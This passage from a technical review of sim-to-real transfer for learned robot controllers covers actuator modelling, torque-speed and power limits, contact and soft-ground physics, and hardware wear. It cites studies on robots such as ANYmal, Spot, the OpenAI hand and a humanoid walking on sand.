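Choosing controllers by their simulated scores may have widened the difference. If a simulator rewards unrealistic behaviour, the best of 100 controllers is likely to be one that exploits this flaw. But designers ordinarily choose a policy to deploy in the same way, so the comparison is fair.

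Tan and colleagues report that controllers did not work on the robot if the simulator left out either the actuator model or the latency. They do not score the two omissions separately, so the relative size of the effects is unknown.

### ANYmal: a motor model learned from data

Minitaur's motors are unusually easy to model because they have no gears. ANYmal, a quadruped, has a series-elastic actuator in each of its 12 joints, in which the motor drives the joint through gears and a spring. The spring protects the gears from impacts and lets the robot measure torque. But it also adds a moving part between the motor and the joint, and the robot's sensors do not measure that part's state directly.

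In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues considered it impractical to write equations for all of this. An earlier analytical model of the actuator had nearly 100 parameters, many of which engineers could not get reliably from measurements or data sheets. They instead trained a small neural network to predict each joint's torque. They kept rigid-body equations for the rest of the robot, since its stiff links and good bearings closely match them.

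The network receives the joint's current position error and velocity, along with their values from 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. It needs this history because the present torque depends on earlier commands that the actuator is still carrying out. Hwangbo and colleagues note that the history has to be longer than the communication delays and the mechanical response time combined.

Collecting the training data took less than four minutes. The robot moved its feet in sine waves at frequencies between 1 and 25 Hz, repeatedly touching the ground, while the researchers disturbed it by hand. Because all 12 actuators are identical, the researchers could pool the recordings into more than a million samples.

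| Data | Learned model, average torque error | Ideal model, average torque error |
|---|---|---|
| Held back from the same recordings | 0.74 N·m | 3.55 N·m |
| Recorded while trained policies ran | 0.97 N·m | 5.74 N·m |

The second row matters more for transfer because the policies moved the robot in ways the training recordings did not fully cover. The learned model's error grew by about 30% but remained a sixth of the ideal model's. The ideal model's error of 5.74 N·m is about 14% of each joint's 40 N·m maximum.

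The team then trained walking policies with three actuator models and ran them on the robot. With the policies trained on the ideal model and an analytical model, the robot's legs shook violently and it could not take a step without falling. The analytical model failed even though it used the real actuator's controller code and the team had spent more than a week tuning it. The policy trained with the learned model walked for five minutes without a failure. A separate high-speed policy reached 1.5 m/s on the robot, close to its simulated 1.58 m/s and 25% above ANYmal's previous record.

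All the walking policies trained on robots with randomly varied masses and centres of mass, but this variation did not compensate for a bad actuator model. Hwangbo and colleagues suspect that the shaking came from delays that the actuator models did not represent properly. The ideal model had no delay, while the analytical model had several that the team had tuned against real data. They explain that no fixed delay fits every movement because the spring's response time changes with the size of the movement.

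### Do complex motors need a learned model?

Work from 2025 weakens the ANYmal result's suggestion that engineers could not model complex actuators accurately enough by hand. Bjelonic and colleagues, at the same laboratory, modelled each joint with only four parameters (inertia, damping, friction and an offset in the measured angle) and added one delay shared by the whole robot, for a total of 49 parameters across 12 joints. They used CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, to fit these parameters to recordings of the robot swinging its legs in the air.

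Policies trained with the fitted models and without dynamics randomization ran on ANYmal, Tytan and a small quadruped called Minimal. Training still varied ground friction and included random pushes. The team also used the method on ten other robots. On ANYmal, the method cut energy use per distance travelled by 32% compared with earlier methods, but part of that saving may come from a new reward that penalizes energy losses.

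The 2025 result shows that a learned network is not the only way to transfer a policy to a robot of this kind. It does not show that the original analytical model could have worked with better tuning, because the hardware had changed. The newer ANYmal's joints can produce up to 89 N·m, more than twice the 2019 figure.

The difference may lie in what engineers measure. In the complete Tytan robot, the inertia fitted to a hip joint was about four times the value expected from tests of a single drive. A simulator built from those tests would have underestimated the joint's inertia, even though the same fitting method had recovered the isolated motor's inertia to within 2%.

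In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with a motor from a humanoid robot. A neural network trained on torque measurements from a test stand predicted the joint's angle with an average error of 14.2 milliradians. Models fitted to recorded joint motion, including one with only three parameters, had errors of 7.5 to 8.7 milliradians. The test-stand data came mostly from constant speeds, so it contained little about acceleration.

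### Backlash and static friction

A fitted inertia or damping value can only correct errors of a certain kind. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) compares a simulated motor of inertia $I_{\text{sim}}$ and damping $D$ with a real one of inertia $J_{\text{real}}$ and damping $d_{\text{real}}$. The relative difference between their responses is

$$\Delta P(s)=\frac{I_{\text{sim}}s+D}{J_{\text{real}}s+d_{\text{real}}}-1$$

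Here $s$ stands for frequency. The damping terms dominate in slow movements and the inertia terms in fast ones. Setting the simulated damping and inertia correctly makes $\Delta P$ zero. But friction and cogging, the slight pull of a motor's magnets towards certain angles, enter the analysis as separate disturbance torques and remain even when $\Delta P$ is zero.

Miller and colleagues estimated joint friction of 0.008 N·m in Spot's hips and 0.180 N·m in its knees, where a screw mechanism transmits the motor's force. At a gain of 60 N·m/rad, overcoming the knee's friction takes a position error of 0.003 radians, or about 0.2 degrees. That error is small for a running robot, but a joint with a lower gain or more gearbox friction might not move in response to much larger corrections.

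Kovalev and colleagues found that a walking robot can veer further off course when its policy is trained in a simulator with the wrong values. They trained one policy for the robot, miniPi, with the simulator's default friction, damping and motor inertia, and another with values fitted to the robot's motion. The robot made ten attempts with each policy to walk straight ahead for seven seconds. With the default values, it covered 1.12 metres and turned 109 degrees from its original heading on average, compared with 1.64 metres and 27 degrees with the fitted values.

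The comparison leaves friction's share unknown because the team changed all three quantities together. It also involves only one trained policy per condition.

Backlash stops a joint each time its motor reverses. Suppose the joint has 1 degree of slack and enough friction to hold it still while the motor crosses that slack. If the motor swings 10 degrees to either side, the joint stops for about 7% of the cycle after each reversal. If the motor swings 2 degrees, the joint stops for about 17% of the cycle, and if it swings half a degree or less, the joint never moves. Unlike a constant delay, this lag grows as the movement shrinks. A simulator that randomizes delay alone can therefore match backlash at one size of movement but not at every size.

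There is less direct evidence about backlash than about delay. The closest case is the OpenAI hand, but OpenAI removed backlash from training only together with other effects.

### Torque limits that depend on speed

A spinning motor also acts as a generator. It produces a voltage, called back-EMF, that opposes the supply and rises with speed, leaving less voltage to drive current through the coils. For the ideal motor that Tan and colleagues started from, the torque is

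$$T=\frac{K\,(V-K\omega)}{R}$$

where $V$ is the supply voltage, $\omega$ the motor's speed, $R$ the electrical resistance and $K$ a constant of the motor. Torque is greatest at standstill and reaches zero when $K\omega$ equals $V$. A simulator that gives a joint the same maximum torque at every speed lets the policy accelerate its legs in ways the real motors cannot.

In their first trials on Spot, Miller and colleagues observed less torque than they expected, slower leg swings and joints that overshot their targets. They then fitted joint friction and a torque-speed limit to recordings from the robot. In the fitted model, a knee can produce up to 97 N·m at speeds up to 9.5 rad/s. Above that speed the limit falls, reaching zero at 25 rad/s. If the fall is linear, about 31 N·m remains at 20 rad/s.

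A policy retrained with the fitted values reached a sustained 5.2 m/s on a running track. The earlier policy's top speed was 3.7 or 3.8 m/s (Miller and colleagues give both figures), and the manufacturer's controller reaches 1.6 m/s. Gaits in which all four feet leave the ground had previously failed on the robot and now worked. The team also slightly adjusted some reward weights before retraining, so the actuator model may not account for all of the improvement.

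At still higher speeds, the usual formula for back-EMF is too generous. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion*, built a model for BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg quadruped that reached 11.65 m/s outdoors and 13.2 m/s on a treadmill. The current that produces torque also induces a second voltage in the spinning motor, which simplified models ignore. Engineers write the two components as $v_q$, which includes the back-EMF, and $v_d$, the additional one. Together they have to satisfy

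$$v_d^2+v_q^2\le V_{\max}^2$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest voltage the driver can apply. A simplified model checks only $v_q$. Suppose the back-EMF takes up 80% of $V_{\max}$ and the additional voltage is twice the voltage needed to overcome the coil's resistance. The full condition then allows 24% less torque than the simplified one. At low speed the additional voltage is small, so a robot can walk well under the simplified model and still run short of torque in a sprint.

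Tao and colleagues trained policies with several motor models and compared the policies in a second simulator. The top speed was 12.4 m/s with their full model, 11.7 with the simplified voltage formula and 11.0 with a torque limit that did not depend on speed. They explain that policies exploit torque the motors cannot deliver, and that the shortfall makes the body pitch back and forth near top speed.

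These three figures come only from simulation, and the test simulator enforced realistic motor limits. If the full model is correct, they show how much a policy loses by training with the wrong limits. Torques and speeds measured during the robot's real sprint agreed closely with the simulated ones, which supports the model. But the team reports no sprint on the real robot with either of the simpler models.

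A simulated torque limit can also be too low. *ZEST* (2026) reports that fixed limits significantly underestimated the torque available at the ankle of Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid, which varies with the joint's position. A policy trained with such limits leaves some of the robot's strength unused, but it does not rely on torque the robot lacks.

### Battery voltage and shared power

The supply voltage $V$ in the motor formula also varies with the battery's charge. Tan and colleagues represented this by randomizing Minitaur's battery voltage between 14.0 and 16.8 volts. For an ideal motor at standstill, the lower voltage reduces the maximum torque by 17%. At half the motor's top speed on a full battery, back-EMF is 8.4 volts. That leaves 8.4 volts to drive current when the battery is full and 5.6 when it is low, so the torque loss is 33%. At 80% of that top speed, the loss is 83%.

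Minitaur's simulator also varied overall motor strength between 80% and 120%. A single strength factor cannot reproduce the effect of a low battery, because it reduces torque by the same percentage at every speed. Varying the voltage in the motor formula does reproduce it, so a partly discharged battery is a parametric problem with a known range.

The simulator sampled one voltage per episode, but a real battery's voltage also drops whenever the motors draw a large current. The drop is therefore likely to be worst during a jump or a sprint, when the robot most needs torque. Aljalbout and colleagues say that simulators rarely model batteries because this drop depends on temperature, age and recent use as well as load.

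Tests of individual motors can miss the effects of voltage drop. Bjelonic and colleagues powered their single drive from four car batteries so that the supply would behave like a perfect voltage source. This is good practice for measuring a motor, but it removes the voltage drop that will occur on the robot.

The best-documented failure from limited power comes from Spot and involves a software limit rather than the battery's voltage. According to *ZEST*, the robot adds up the mechanical power and electrical losses requested by all its joints and reduces the torque of some joints if the total is too high. The torque available to one knee therefore depends on what the other 11 joints are doing.

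Miller and colleagues did not model this limit. Even with their fitted friction and torque-speed curves, the real robot struggled to produce enough torque to swing its legs forward, and it swung them more slowly than in simulation. Their policy tolerated the shortfall better than the earlier one, but the mismatch remained at a commanded speed of 4 m/s.

Even an accurate model of each motor can miss limits that the motors share. The learned network for ANYmal predicts a joint's torque only from that joint's own errors and velocities. Hwangbo and colleagues acknowledged that treating joints as independent might fail for robots whose hydraulic actuators share one pressure reservoir. Spot's electric motors similarly share a power budget. To train Spot to do continuous backflips, the *ZEST* team added the power limiter to the simulator, along with friction and losses in the gears.

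## Which kinds of contact and friction does the simulator lack?

Even when a joint receives the right torque, the robot can only use it by pushing on something, usually the ground or an object. Physics engines largely agree on how a jointed body moves when it isn't touching anything. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) write in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* that popular engines differ mainly in how they handle impacts and friction.

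### How a physics engine computes contact

At each time step, the engine finds the places where two shapes touch or overlap. It usually represents each place by one or a few points and computes a force at each point. The normal part of the force pushes the surfaces apart, and the tangential part, friction, resists sliding. Coulomb's law limits friction to a fixed fraction of the normal force:

$$\|f_t\|\le \mu f_n$$

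Here $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. The forces that satisfy this rule form a cone around the normal direction, called the friction cone. The contact sticks while the force needed to prevent sliding lies inside the cone and slides otherwise. Some engines replace the cone with a pyramid, which is faster to compute. If the pyramid limits friction separately along two axes, a foot pushed diagonally can get 41% more grip than one pushed along either axis.

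Perfectly rigid bodies would never overlap, but enforcing this exactly is computationally expensive. Drake, an engine common in robotics research, instead lets surfaces overlap slightly and pushes them apart with a force that grows with the overlap $\delta$:

$$f_n = k\,(1+b\,\dot\delta)_+\,\delta_+$$

The stiffness $k$ sets how hard the surfaces push back, $b$ sets how much energy the collision absorbs, and the plus signs replace negative values with zero. Acosta and colleagues fitted a stiffness of 10,800 N/m to a small plastic cube, at which the cube would sink a third of a millimetre into the table when balanced on one point. MuJoCo also softens its contacts. Bullet starts from rigid contacts, but its solver may stop before finding an exact solution, and a spring-like correction then removes the remaining overlap.

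According to Aljalbout and colleagues, such models leave out how real materials deform under pressure, how friction varies with sliding speed, and how contacts alternate between sticking, slipping and separating.

### What a friction coefficient cannot imitate

According to Acosta and colleagues, designers rarely randomize any contact parameter except friction. A wide range of $\mu$ covers floors from slippery to grippy, but several common effects do not correspond to any value of $\mu$.

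Friction often drops once a surface starts to slide. A robot's foot might have a friction coefficient of 0.6 while it sticks and 0.4 while it slides. If the foot pushes sideways half as hard as it presses down, it holds until a knock starts it sliding. Friction is then weaker than the sideways push, so the slide accelerates. A simulated floor with a single coefficient can't reproduce this. At 0.55, the foot holds but comes to rest again after the knock, and at 0.45 it slides from the start. A policy can therefore train on every coefficient from 0.3 to 1.2 without encountering a floor where a foot holds until it slips and then keeps sliding.

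Physics engines can also lack a sharp boundary between sticking and slipping. Drake makes friction a smooth function of sliding speed, so a box on a slope must creep slightly to experience any friction. Acosta and colleagues cite earlier observations of objects in MuJoCo gliding without quite touching the surface.

Changing $\mu$ does not add rolling resistance, because a rigid ball rolling steadily across a level, rigid floor needs no friction force. A real ball and floor deform, which shifts the supporting force slightly ahead of the ball's centre and slows the ball. An engine needs a separate term for this effect, such as the rolling parameters that OpenAI's team suspected it should have randomized for its sphere.

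A soft fingertip flattens against an object and touches it over a patch, which can resist twisting. For a round patch of radius $a$ under even pressure, the maximum torque is

$$\tau_{\max}=\tfrac{2}{3}\,\mu f_n a$$

A finger pressing with 10 N over a contact patch of 5 mm radius, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, can resist a twisting torque of 0.017 N·m. Two such fingers can hold a 200-gram bar level while pinching it 1.5 cm from its centre of mass. If the simulator models each finger's contact as a single point, the patch radius is zero, so friction provides no twisting torque whatever the coefficient, and the simulated bar swings down.

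Snagging depends on shape. On a flat surface, friction can resist a sideways push only up to $\mu$ times the pressing force. When an edge drops into a recess, like the screw hole in OpenAI's robot hand, the recess wall pushes back with whatever force is needed to stop it. A very high friction coefficient could also stop the object, but it would do so all over the palm and in every direction.

These are all structural mismatches, but correcting one does not always require a full physical model. *Surrogate compliance modeling enables reinforcement learned locomotion gaits for soft robots* (2025) keeps a rigid-body simulator and adds variables that stand in for the bending of soft parts, so simulation stays fast enough for training.

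### Simulated impacts and real ones

*Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (Collins, Howard and Leitner, 2018) used motion capture to compare several simulators with a real arm and found significant discrepancies. Acosta and colleagues studied impacts, using 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They simulated each toss from its real starting state and searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced the recordings. A tilt test had given a real friction coefficient of 0.18.

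| Engine | Best-fitting friction | Average position error | Average rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 13.5% of the cube's width | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 25.1% | 21.7° |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 14.9% | 16.5° |

The best-fitting coefficient in Bullet is twice the measured value, and the one in Drake is about half of it. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each engine may need a different value to compensate for effects it does not model, though they did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the mismatch makes it harder to choose a randomized range. If a designer measured 0.18 and varied it by 30% either way, as OpenAI did with its hand's default friction, the range would run from 0.13 to 0.23, which includes the true coefficient but excludes the values that work best in Drake and Bullet.

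Some errors were also much larger than the average. Drake and Bullet produced too little bounce. This usually mattered little, but occasionally the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and the two came to rest on different faces. MuJoCo's cube bounced more, but its contacts were too soft and lasted too long, and no setting fixed this across all the tosses. All three engines did poorly on some of the same tosses. Many of these involved an edge or corner hitting the table with friction, but the team found no property that clearly distinguished them from the rest.

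Acosta and colleagues consider extensive tuning of contact parameters unnecessary, because the engines reproduced most of the motion over a wide range of stiffness and damping. They also considered Isaac Gym, a popular engine for training legged robots, but it was quite inaccurate on their data because users could not change the softness of its contacts at the time.

The team's second test used 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. They fed the measured motor torques into Drake and MuJoCo and compared the simulated motion with the real motion over 50 milliseconds around each landing. Both engines matched the pelvis's vertical velocity well. The friction coefficient hardly affected the result because the feet did not slip, so the test doesn't show how accurately the engines simulate landings on a slippery floor.

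When Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, both simulated robots twisted more than the real one. Acosta and colleagues think the real feet may have resisted twisting because they touched the ground over patches, while the simulated feet touched it at points. This explanation fits the fingertip calculation but is still a guess, which they could test by adding twisting resistance to the simulated feet and replaying the same landings.

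### Tight fits

Once the contact stiffness was high enough, changing it made little difference to the tossed cube, but it can affect whether a simulated peg fits into a hole. With the stiffness fitted to the cube, a peg pressed against the rim with 10 N would overlap it by 0.93 mm. If the real clearance is 0.05 mm on each side, the simulated peg can slide past a misalignment that would jam the real one. Varying friction does not prevent this, because the peg gets through by overlapping the wall.

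Keeping the overlap below 0.05 mm at the same force requires a stiffness of 200,000 N/m, about 19 times higher. Stiffer contacts require shorter time steps, which slow training. Acosta and colleagues note that roboticists often choose stiffness to make simulation faster and may be only vaguely aware of the realism they lose.

A manipulation policy can fail on the real robot for reasons other than contact. Aljalbout and colleagues describe unexpected slipping and unstable grasps as symptoms of simplistic contact assumptions, but a badly placed camera or a slow gripper could cause the same symptoms. *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) separates some of these causes by comparing a carefully calibrated simulator with an uncalibrated one. The two differ in their cameras, arm control and hand response but have identical contact settings, so any difference in the results comes from the calibration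 and not from contact. The study describes its contact settings as effective simulation parameters, not measured properties of the materials, and it is sensible to read the friction values fitted to the cube the same way.

### Why sand is not a slippery floor

Legged robots provide the most direct evidence on missing contact physics, because researchers can train one policy on rigid ground and another on soft ground, then run both outdoors. Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GM-Loco*, did this with a Unitree G1 humanoid. Their ground model, called resistive force theory, divides the surface of the foot into small patches and adds up the forces on the buried ones:

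$$F=\int_{S}\alpha\,|z|\,\mathbb{1}_{z<0}\,dS$$

Here $|z|$ is a patch's depth and $\alpha$ is the force per unit of area and depth. The value of $\alpha$ depends on the patch's tilt and direction of motion, the density of the sand and the friction between its grains. In the team's version of the formula, raising the friction between grains from 0.4 to 0.6 makes the sand about three and a half times stronger. The friction between foot and sand only limits the tangential part of the force.

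When a flat foot sinks slowly, the ground supports it with a force proportional to its depth. A robot that shifts its weight from two feet to one therefore doubles the load on that foot and roughly doubles its depth. A rigid floor can't reproduce this sinking at any friction coefficient. *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface* (2026) makes the same basic objection to standard collision models and uses a related force law to study a learned gait on simulated lunar soil.

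A springy floor approximates soft ground more closely. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MILD*, discuss an earlier humanoid study that randomized MuJoCo's spring-and-damper contact for this purpose. They accept that some settings may capture part of the behaviour but consider the approximation fundamentally limited. A spring returns to its original height when the foot lifts, whereas sand keeps the footprint. Grains also pack into a cone under the foot and move with it. This adds inertia, so the ground resists a fast step more than a slow one.

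In a 2023 *Science Robotics* study, Suyoung Choi, Jemin Hwangbo and others at the Korean university KAIST used a packed-cone model of deforming ground to train RaiBo, a quadruped. Popular Science's *This Korean robodog proves running on sand isn't just for 'Baywatch'* reported that the robot ran at roughly 3 m/s along a beach with its feet fully buried. According to Tech Briefs, it could also walk and turn on an air mattress. Choi said that close contact experience with deforming ground had proved essential for such terrain. That is too strong as a general rule, since *Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain* reports a policy that coped with mud and snow without training on either.

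Controllers that engineers write by hand also have this problem. *STANCE* (2019) notes that most whole-body controllers, which compute a legged robot's joint torques from equations of motion, fail to generalize beyond rigid ground. It addresses this by estimating the terrain's softness while the robot walks.

### Rigid-trained and sand-trained humanoids

Kamohara and colleagues used the same learning algorithm to train policies on rigid ground and on their granular model. They first tested the policies in a more detailed simulation that treats sand as a continuous material, at commanded speeds of 1.0 to 2.5 m/s and with 100 episodes per result. They then tested the real robot at commanded speeds of 0.5 to 2.5 m/s. The dry-sand tests took place on a beach volleyball court.

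| Test ground | Trained on rigid ground | Trained on granular ground |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated basalt | 98% success | 100% success |
| Simulated sand | 0% | 100% |
| Simulated poppy seeds | 0% | 100% |
| Real dry sand | good up to 1.0 m/s, much worse at 1.5, fails above that | stable up to 2.5 m/s |
| Real basalt | fails at every speed | walks or runs at every speed |

Changing the simulated ground used in training changed the outcome on the real robot, which is good evidence that the contact model mattered. The hardware results don't include trial counts, so the failure speeds are approximate.

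The detailed simulation was badly wrong about the rigid-trained policy. It predicted near-perfect success on basalt, where the real robot could not keep its balance at any speed, and complete failure on sand, where the real robot walked well at 1.0 m/s. Kamohara and colleagues attribute the basalt failures to a combination of slipping and uneven ground, since the real basalt was rougher and less uniform than the volleyball court, but they did not test this explanation separately. Repeating the trials on basalt raked level would show how much the unevenness contributed.

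They also trained a policy on a hybrid ground, where the vertical force grew with depth, as in sand, but the sideways force came from ordinary Coulomb friction. On moderately difficult simulated ground, this policy and the one trained on the full model both succeeded every time. On deep, loose sand, the hybrid policy succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 85% for the full-model policy. Randomization improved the hybrid policy but did not close the gap on difficult terrain.

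A policy trained on the ground model from *MILD* scored 8% on the deep sand. Choi's original model, designed for a quadruped's small feet, produced so much slip under a humanoid's large feet that the team could not train with it reliably. These results all come from simulation, and the test favours the full model because its coefficients come from data generated by the same kind of simulation. The ranking might be different on a real beach.

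Luo and colleagues designed their soft-ground model for large feet and tested it mainly on foam, rubber and natural surfaces. It divides the foot into 154 elements, each of which can sink to a different depth. Their 12-joint biped completed ten forward-and-backward walks at 1.2 m/s on each of seven surfaces without failing. On polyurethane foam, policies trained with rigid ground or simpler soft-ground models lost stability or drove joints to their limits.

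Luo and colleagues blame these failures on low foot clearance, which they say the policies learned because their training included too narrow a range of contacts. They observed the low steps but only inferred that these caused the failures. If they are right, training on rigid ground with a reward for lifting the feet higher might fix much of the problem without any model of foam, though they did not try this.

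They also compared their policy with two published ones trained without a detailed soft-ground model. At 1.2 m/s, their policy had a cost of transport (power divided by the product of weight and speed) of 0.83, compared with 1.08 and 1.42 for the others. The policies also differed in their networks and training methods, so the contact model may account for only part of the difference.

A policy trained on sand can still fail when the ground changes underfoot. Kamohara and colleagues walked the G1 onto a pile of loosely packed sand at 0.5 m/s. With a comparison policy that had no terrain estimator, the robot dragged its feet and lost its balance. With their full policy, which infers the ground's stiffness from the recent motion of the joints and body, the robot kept its feet clear and continued walking.

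## What happens as the hardware wears, heats up and is repaired?

A robot's hardware can change after training, just as the ground can. Its motors warm up within minutes, its rubber and gears wear over weeks, and a repair can alter its calibration in an afternoon. The policy stays the same unless someone retrains it, so a robot that was inside the randomized range during its first trials can later move outside that range.

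### How a robot drifts out of range

Some wear only changes the value of a quantity the simulator already models. Loose gears have more backlash, and worn rubber has a different friction coefficient. How long the value stays in range depends on where it started. OpenAI's friction range for its robot hand extended 30% below the default. If the real friction started at the default and lost 2% of its original value every 100 trials, it would leave the range after 1,500 trials. If it started 20% below the default because of a calibration error, it would leave after about 600.

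Simulating other changes requires a term that the simulator may lack. For example, if a tendon runs over a pulley with a radius of 10 mm and permanently stretches by 1 mm, the joint sits about 6 degrees away from the angle that the motor's position implies. A cable that crosses a joint pulls on it like a weak spring, and the pull depends on the joint's angle and the cable's route. Varying mass or damping reproduces neither effect. A technician who replaces the cable may route it differently, which changes the pull.

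Heat acts faster than wear. The electrical resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so a hot motor draws less current at the same voltage and produces less torque. Under a steady load, a simple model of the motor's temperature rise is

$$\Delta T(t)=\Delta T_\infty\,(1-e^{-t/\tau})$$

where $\Delta T_\infty$ is the final rise and $\tau$ sets how quickly the motor approaches it. The table shows a motor with a final rise of 60 °C and a $\tau$ of 20 minutes.

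| Running time | Temperature rise | Torque lost at standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 °C | 1% |
| 5 minutes | 13 °C | 5% |
| 50 minutes | 55 °C | 18% |
| 160 minutes | 60 °C | 19% |

These values are illustrative, but they show how a short trial can miss most of the effect. Many motor drivers also raise the voltage to compensate for the extra resistance, so the loss appears only when the driver reaches its voltage limit, which happens first at high speed.

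A motor strength range of 80% to 120%, like Minitaur's, includes even the largest loss in the table. But if strength stays constant within each episode, the policy never trains on a motor that weakens during an episode. Such a range suits slow wear better, because a worn part barely changes within an episode.

### The same policy a year later

The best-documented case of a policy failing on changed hardware comes from OpenAI, whose 2018 policy for turning a block reached a median of 13 rotations. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) ran the same policy on the laboratory's updated setup, and the median fell to 2. The ten trials gave 17, 10, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 rotations.

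The difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the trials. In the pairwise comparison also used for the hold-out experiment, the original run wins 84.5 of 100 pairs, well above the 77 needed for significance.

Akkaya and colleagues write that the policy did worse "presumably" because both the physical setup and the simulation had changed. The new simulator can explain why the policy's simulated score also fell, but changing the simulator does not by itself affect how an already trained policy moves a real hand. The drop on the real hand must therefore come from the hardware, the software that runs it, or the trial conditions.

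Much of the hardware had changed. The team had extended the rubber on the fingers for a better grip and rerouted the tracking lights' cables so that the cables would wear less. It had also fitted a larger pulley at the wrist, which more than tripled the life of the tendon there, and new tensioners, which made the finger tendons last roughly five to ten times longer. The team also began setting each motor's maximum torque by hand, keeping it as low as possible while still letting the hand reach commanded positions reliably.

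The re-run does not isolate the effect of wear, because many of the changes to the hand were deliberate improvements. Improvements can still spoil movements that the policy learned on the old hand. For example, a larger pulley turns the wrist less for the same length of tendon, and extra rubber makes a block harder to slide. Refitting the old parts one at a time and running the same policy after each change would show which changes mattered.

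The team trained a new policy with the 2018 ranges in the updated simulator, and it failed too. This suggests that those ranges no longer suited the hand.

| Policy | Setup | Mean in simulation | Mean on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy | 2018 | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| 2018 policy | 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| New policy, 2018 ranges | 2019 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |

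The new policy did about as well in simulation as the old one had in 2018, so poor learning does not explain its failure. Akkaya and colleagues note that they had not tuned the simulator and ranges by hand to match the changed hardware, as they had in 2018. The hand was still capable of the task, since policies trained with automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens the ranges by algorithm, did far better.

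Part of the mismatch may predate the upgrades. The original simulator moved the last two joints of each finger by roughly the same amount, whereas on the real hand the joint nearer the palm bends first. Akkaya and colleagues added a simulated tendon to reproduce this and recalibrated the joints. They compared policies trained in the old and new simulators on a simplified Rubik's cube, with ten real trials each. The median rose from 5 face rotations with the old simulator to 15.5 with the new one. Because the tendon model and the calibration changed together, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from correcting the simulator's structure and how much from correcting its parameters.

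### Breakages and repairs

Andrychowicz and colleagues describe breakages of the robot hand as one of the key challenges in their 2018 experiments, and report that repairs often altered some aspect of the system. The joint that tilts the wrist broke most often, probably because it carries the largest load. When the team used cameras to locate the block, they found it helpful to wipe the block clean of debris from the hand between trials.

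Because of the repairs, the team collected many of its results at different times, including those comparing networks with and without memory. The policy with memory had a median of 13 rotations, and the two training runs without it had medians of 3.5 and 3. The re-run shows that changes to the hand can produce a similar drop with the same policy. The hand probably changed less during the 2018 experiments than over the following year, but its condition may still explain part of the difference. The hold-out trials avoid this problem because the team interleaved them.

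By 2019 OpenAI had built a monitoring system that recorded sensor data and could detect a breaking tendon in real time. It was meant to ensure that every experiment ran on a fully functional robot. Testing only on working robots makes comparisons between policies fairer, but it also keeps worn or damaged hardware out of the results.

### Heat and wear in later robot hands

Handa, Allshire and colleagues (*DeXtreme*, 2022) trained a similar block-turning policy for the Allegro Hand, which has four fingers and uses motors instead of tendons. They ran ten trials of their best policy on each of three days, partly to capture differences in temperature, lighting and dynamics. The daily medians were 14, 20.5 and 12.

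Handa and colleagues conclude that their policies were mostly robust to changes between days. The data are consistent with this, but also with a moderate decline. When results from the day with a median of 20.5 are paired with results from the day with a median of 12, the first day's result is better in only 55 of 100 pairs, which is close to chance. The study lists results for all three kinds of test in descending order of mean score, which could reflect a decline over time or just the way the team sorted its table.

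Heat and wear damaged the hand throughout the project. Ribbon cables in the fingers sometimes broke or burned, which disabled the joints they served, and smoke once came out of the hand. The team regularly replaced cables and tightened screws, and it rested the hand for a few hours after every 10 to 15 trials. A set of ten trials fits between rests, so the scores give little evidence of how the hand would perform over hours of continuous use.

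To protect the hardware, the team also ran the policy under conditions it had not trained on. A filter smoothed the policy's commands, and its smoothing factor fell from 0.2 to 0.15 during training. On the real hand, the team used 0.1, which slowed the fingers further and helped prevent breakages and burned cables. The team got its best results on the real hand with this setting, so leaving the training conditions does not always cause failure.

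Most of the trials used a worn-out thumb with a loose wire. Handa and colleagues cite the high scores as a sign of robustness, but they also list the faulty thumb among possible reasons for falling short of OpenAI's best result. Both readings are plausible, and only a comparison with a healthy thumb could show how much the fault lowered the scores. The team acknowledges that it did not run rigorous experiments to support these observations.

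A change in friction caused more obvious trouble. The team had put tape on the fingers and palm for an unrelated grasping task. The tape stopped the cube from sliding smoothly, and the fingers pushed aggressively when it got stuck. The team removed the tape from the palm but kept it on the sides of the fingers, where it improved the grip. OpenAI's extended rubber may have had a similar effect on the 2018 policy, but nobody tested this.

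For tendon-driven hands, the evidence concerns stretching under load more than wear. *Getting the Ball Rolling* (2023) describes policies that froze on the real robot after a few seconds. The researchers improved performance by multiplying the measured joint positions by 0.5 before passing them to the policy. They suspect that the tendon stretched as a finger pressed on the ball, which made the joint angle estimate inaccurate. The improvement is consistent with this explanation but does not measure the stretch.

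*Tendon Force Modeling for Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) records a tendon's force with an in-line load cell, then trains a model to predict that force from the motor's position signals. The model describes the tendon as it was during the recordings. If the tendon later stretches permanently, engineers would have to check whether the same motor signals still produce the same force.

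Tendon wear and cable drag are plausible causes of failure, but these hand studies don't measure their effects. None compares the same simulation-trained policy before and after a tendon has worn, or with and without a cable pulling on a joint. These are only a few papers, so others may have made such measurements.

*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), reports that wear on a robot gripper's fingers consistently lowered a grasping policy's performance by 5% within as few as 800 grasps. This shows that ordinary use can quickly make a robot differ from the one a policy was trained for, although the policy learned from grasps on real robots, so this was not a sim-to-real failure. The review also warns that learned walking policies can stop working after a few weeks in extreme cases, but gives no measurements.

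### Long runs outside the laboratory

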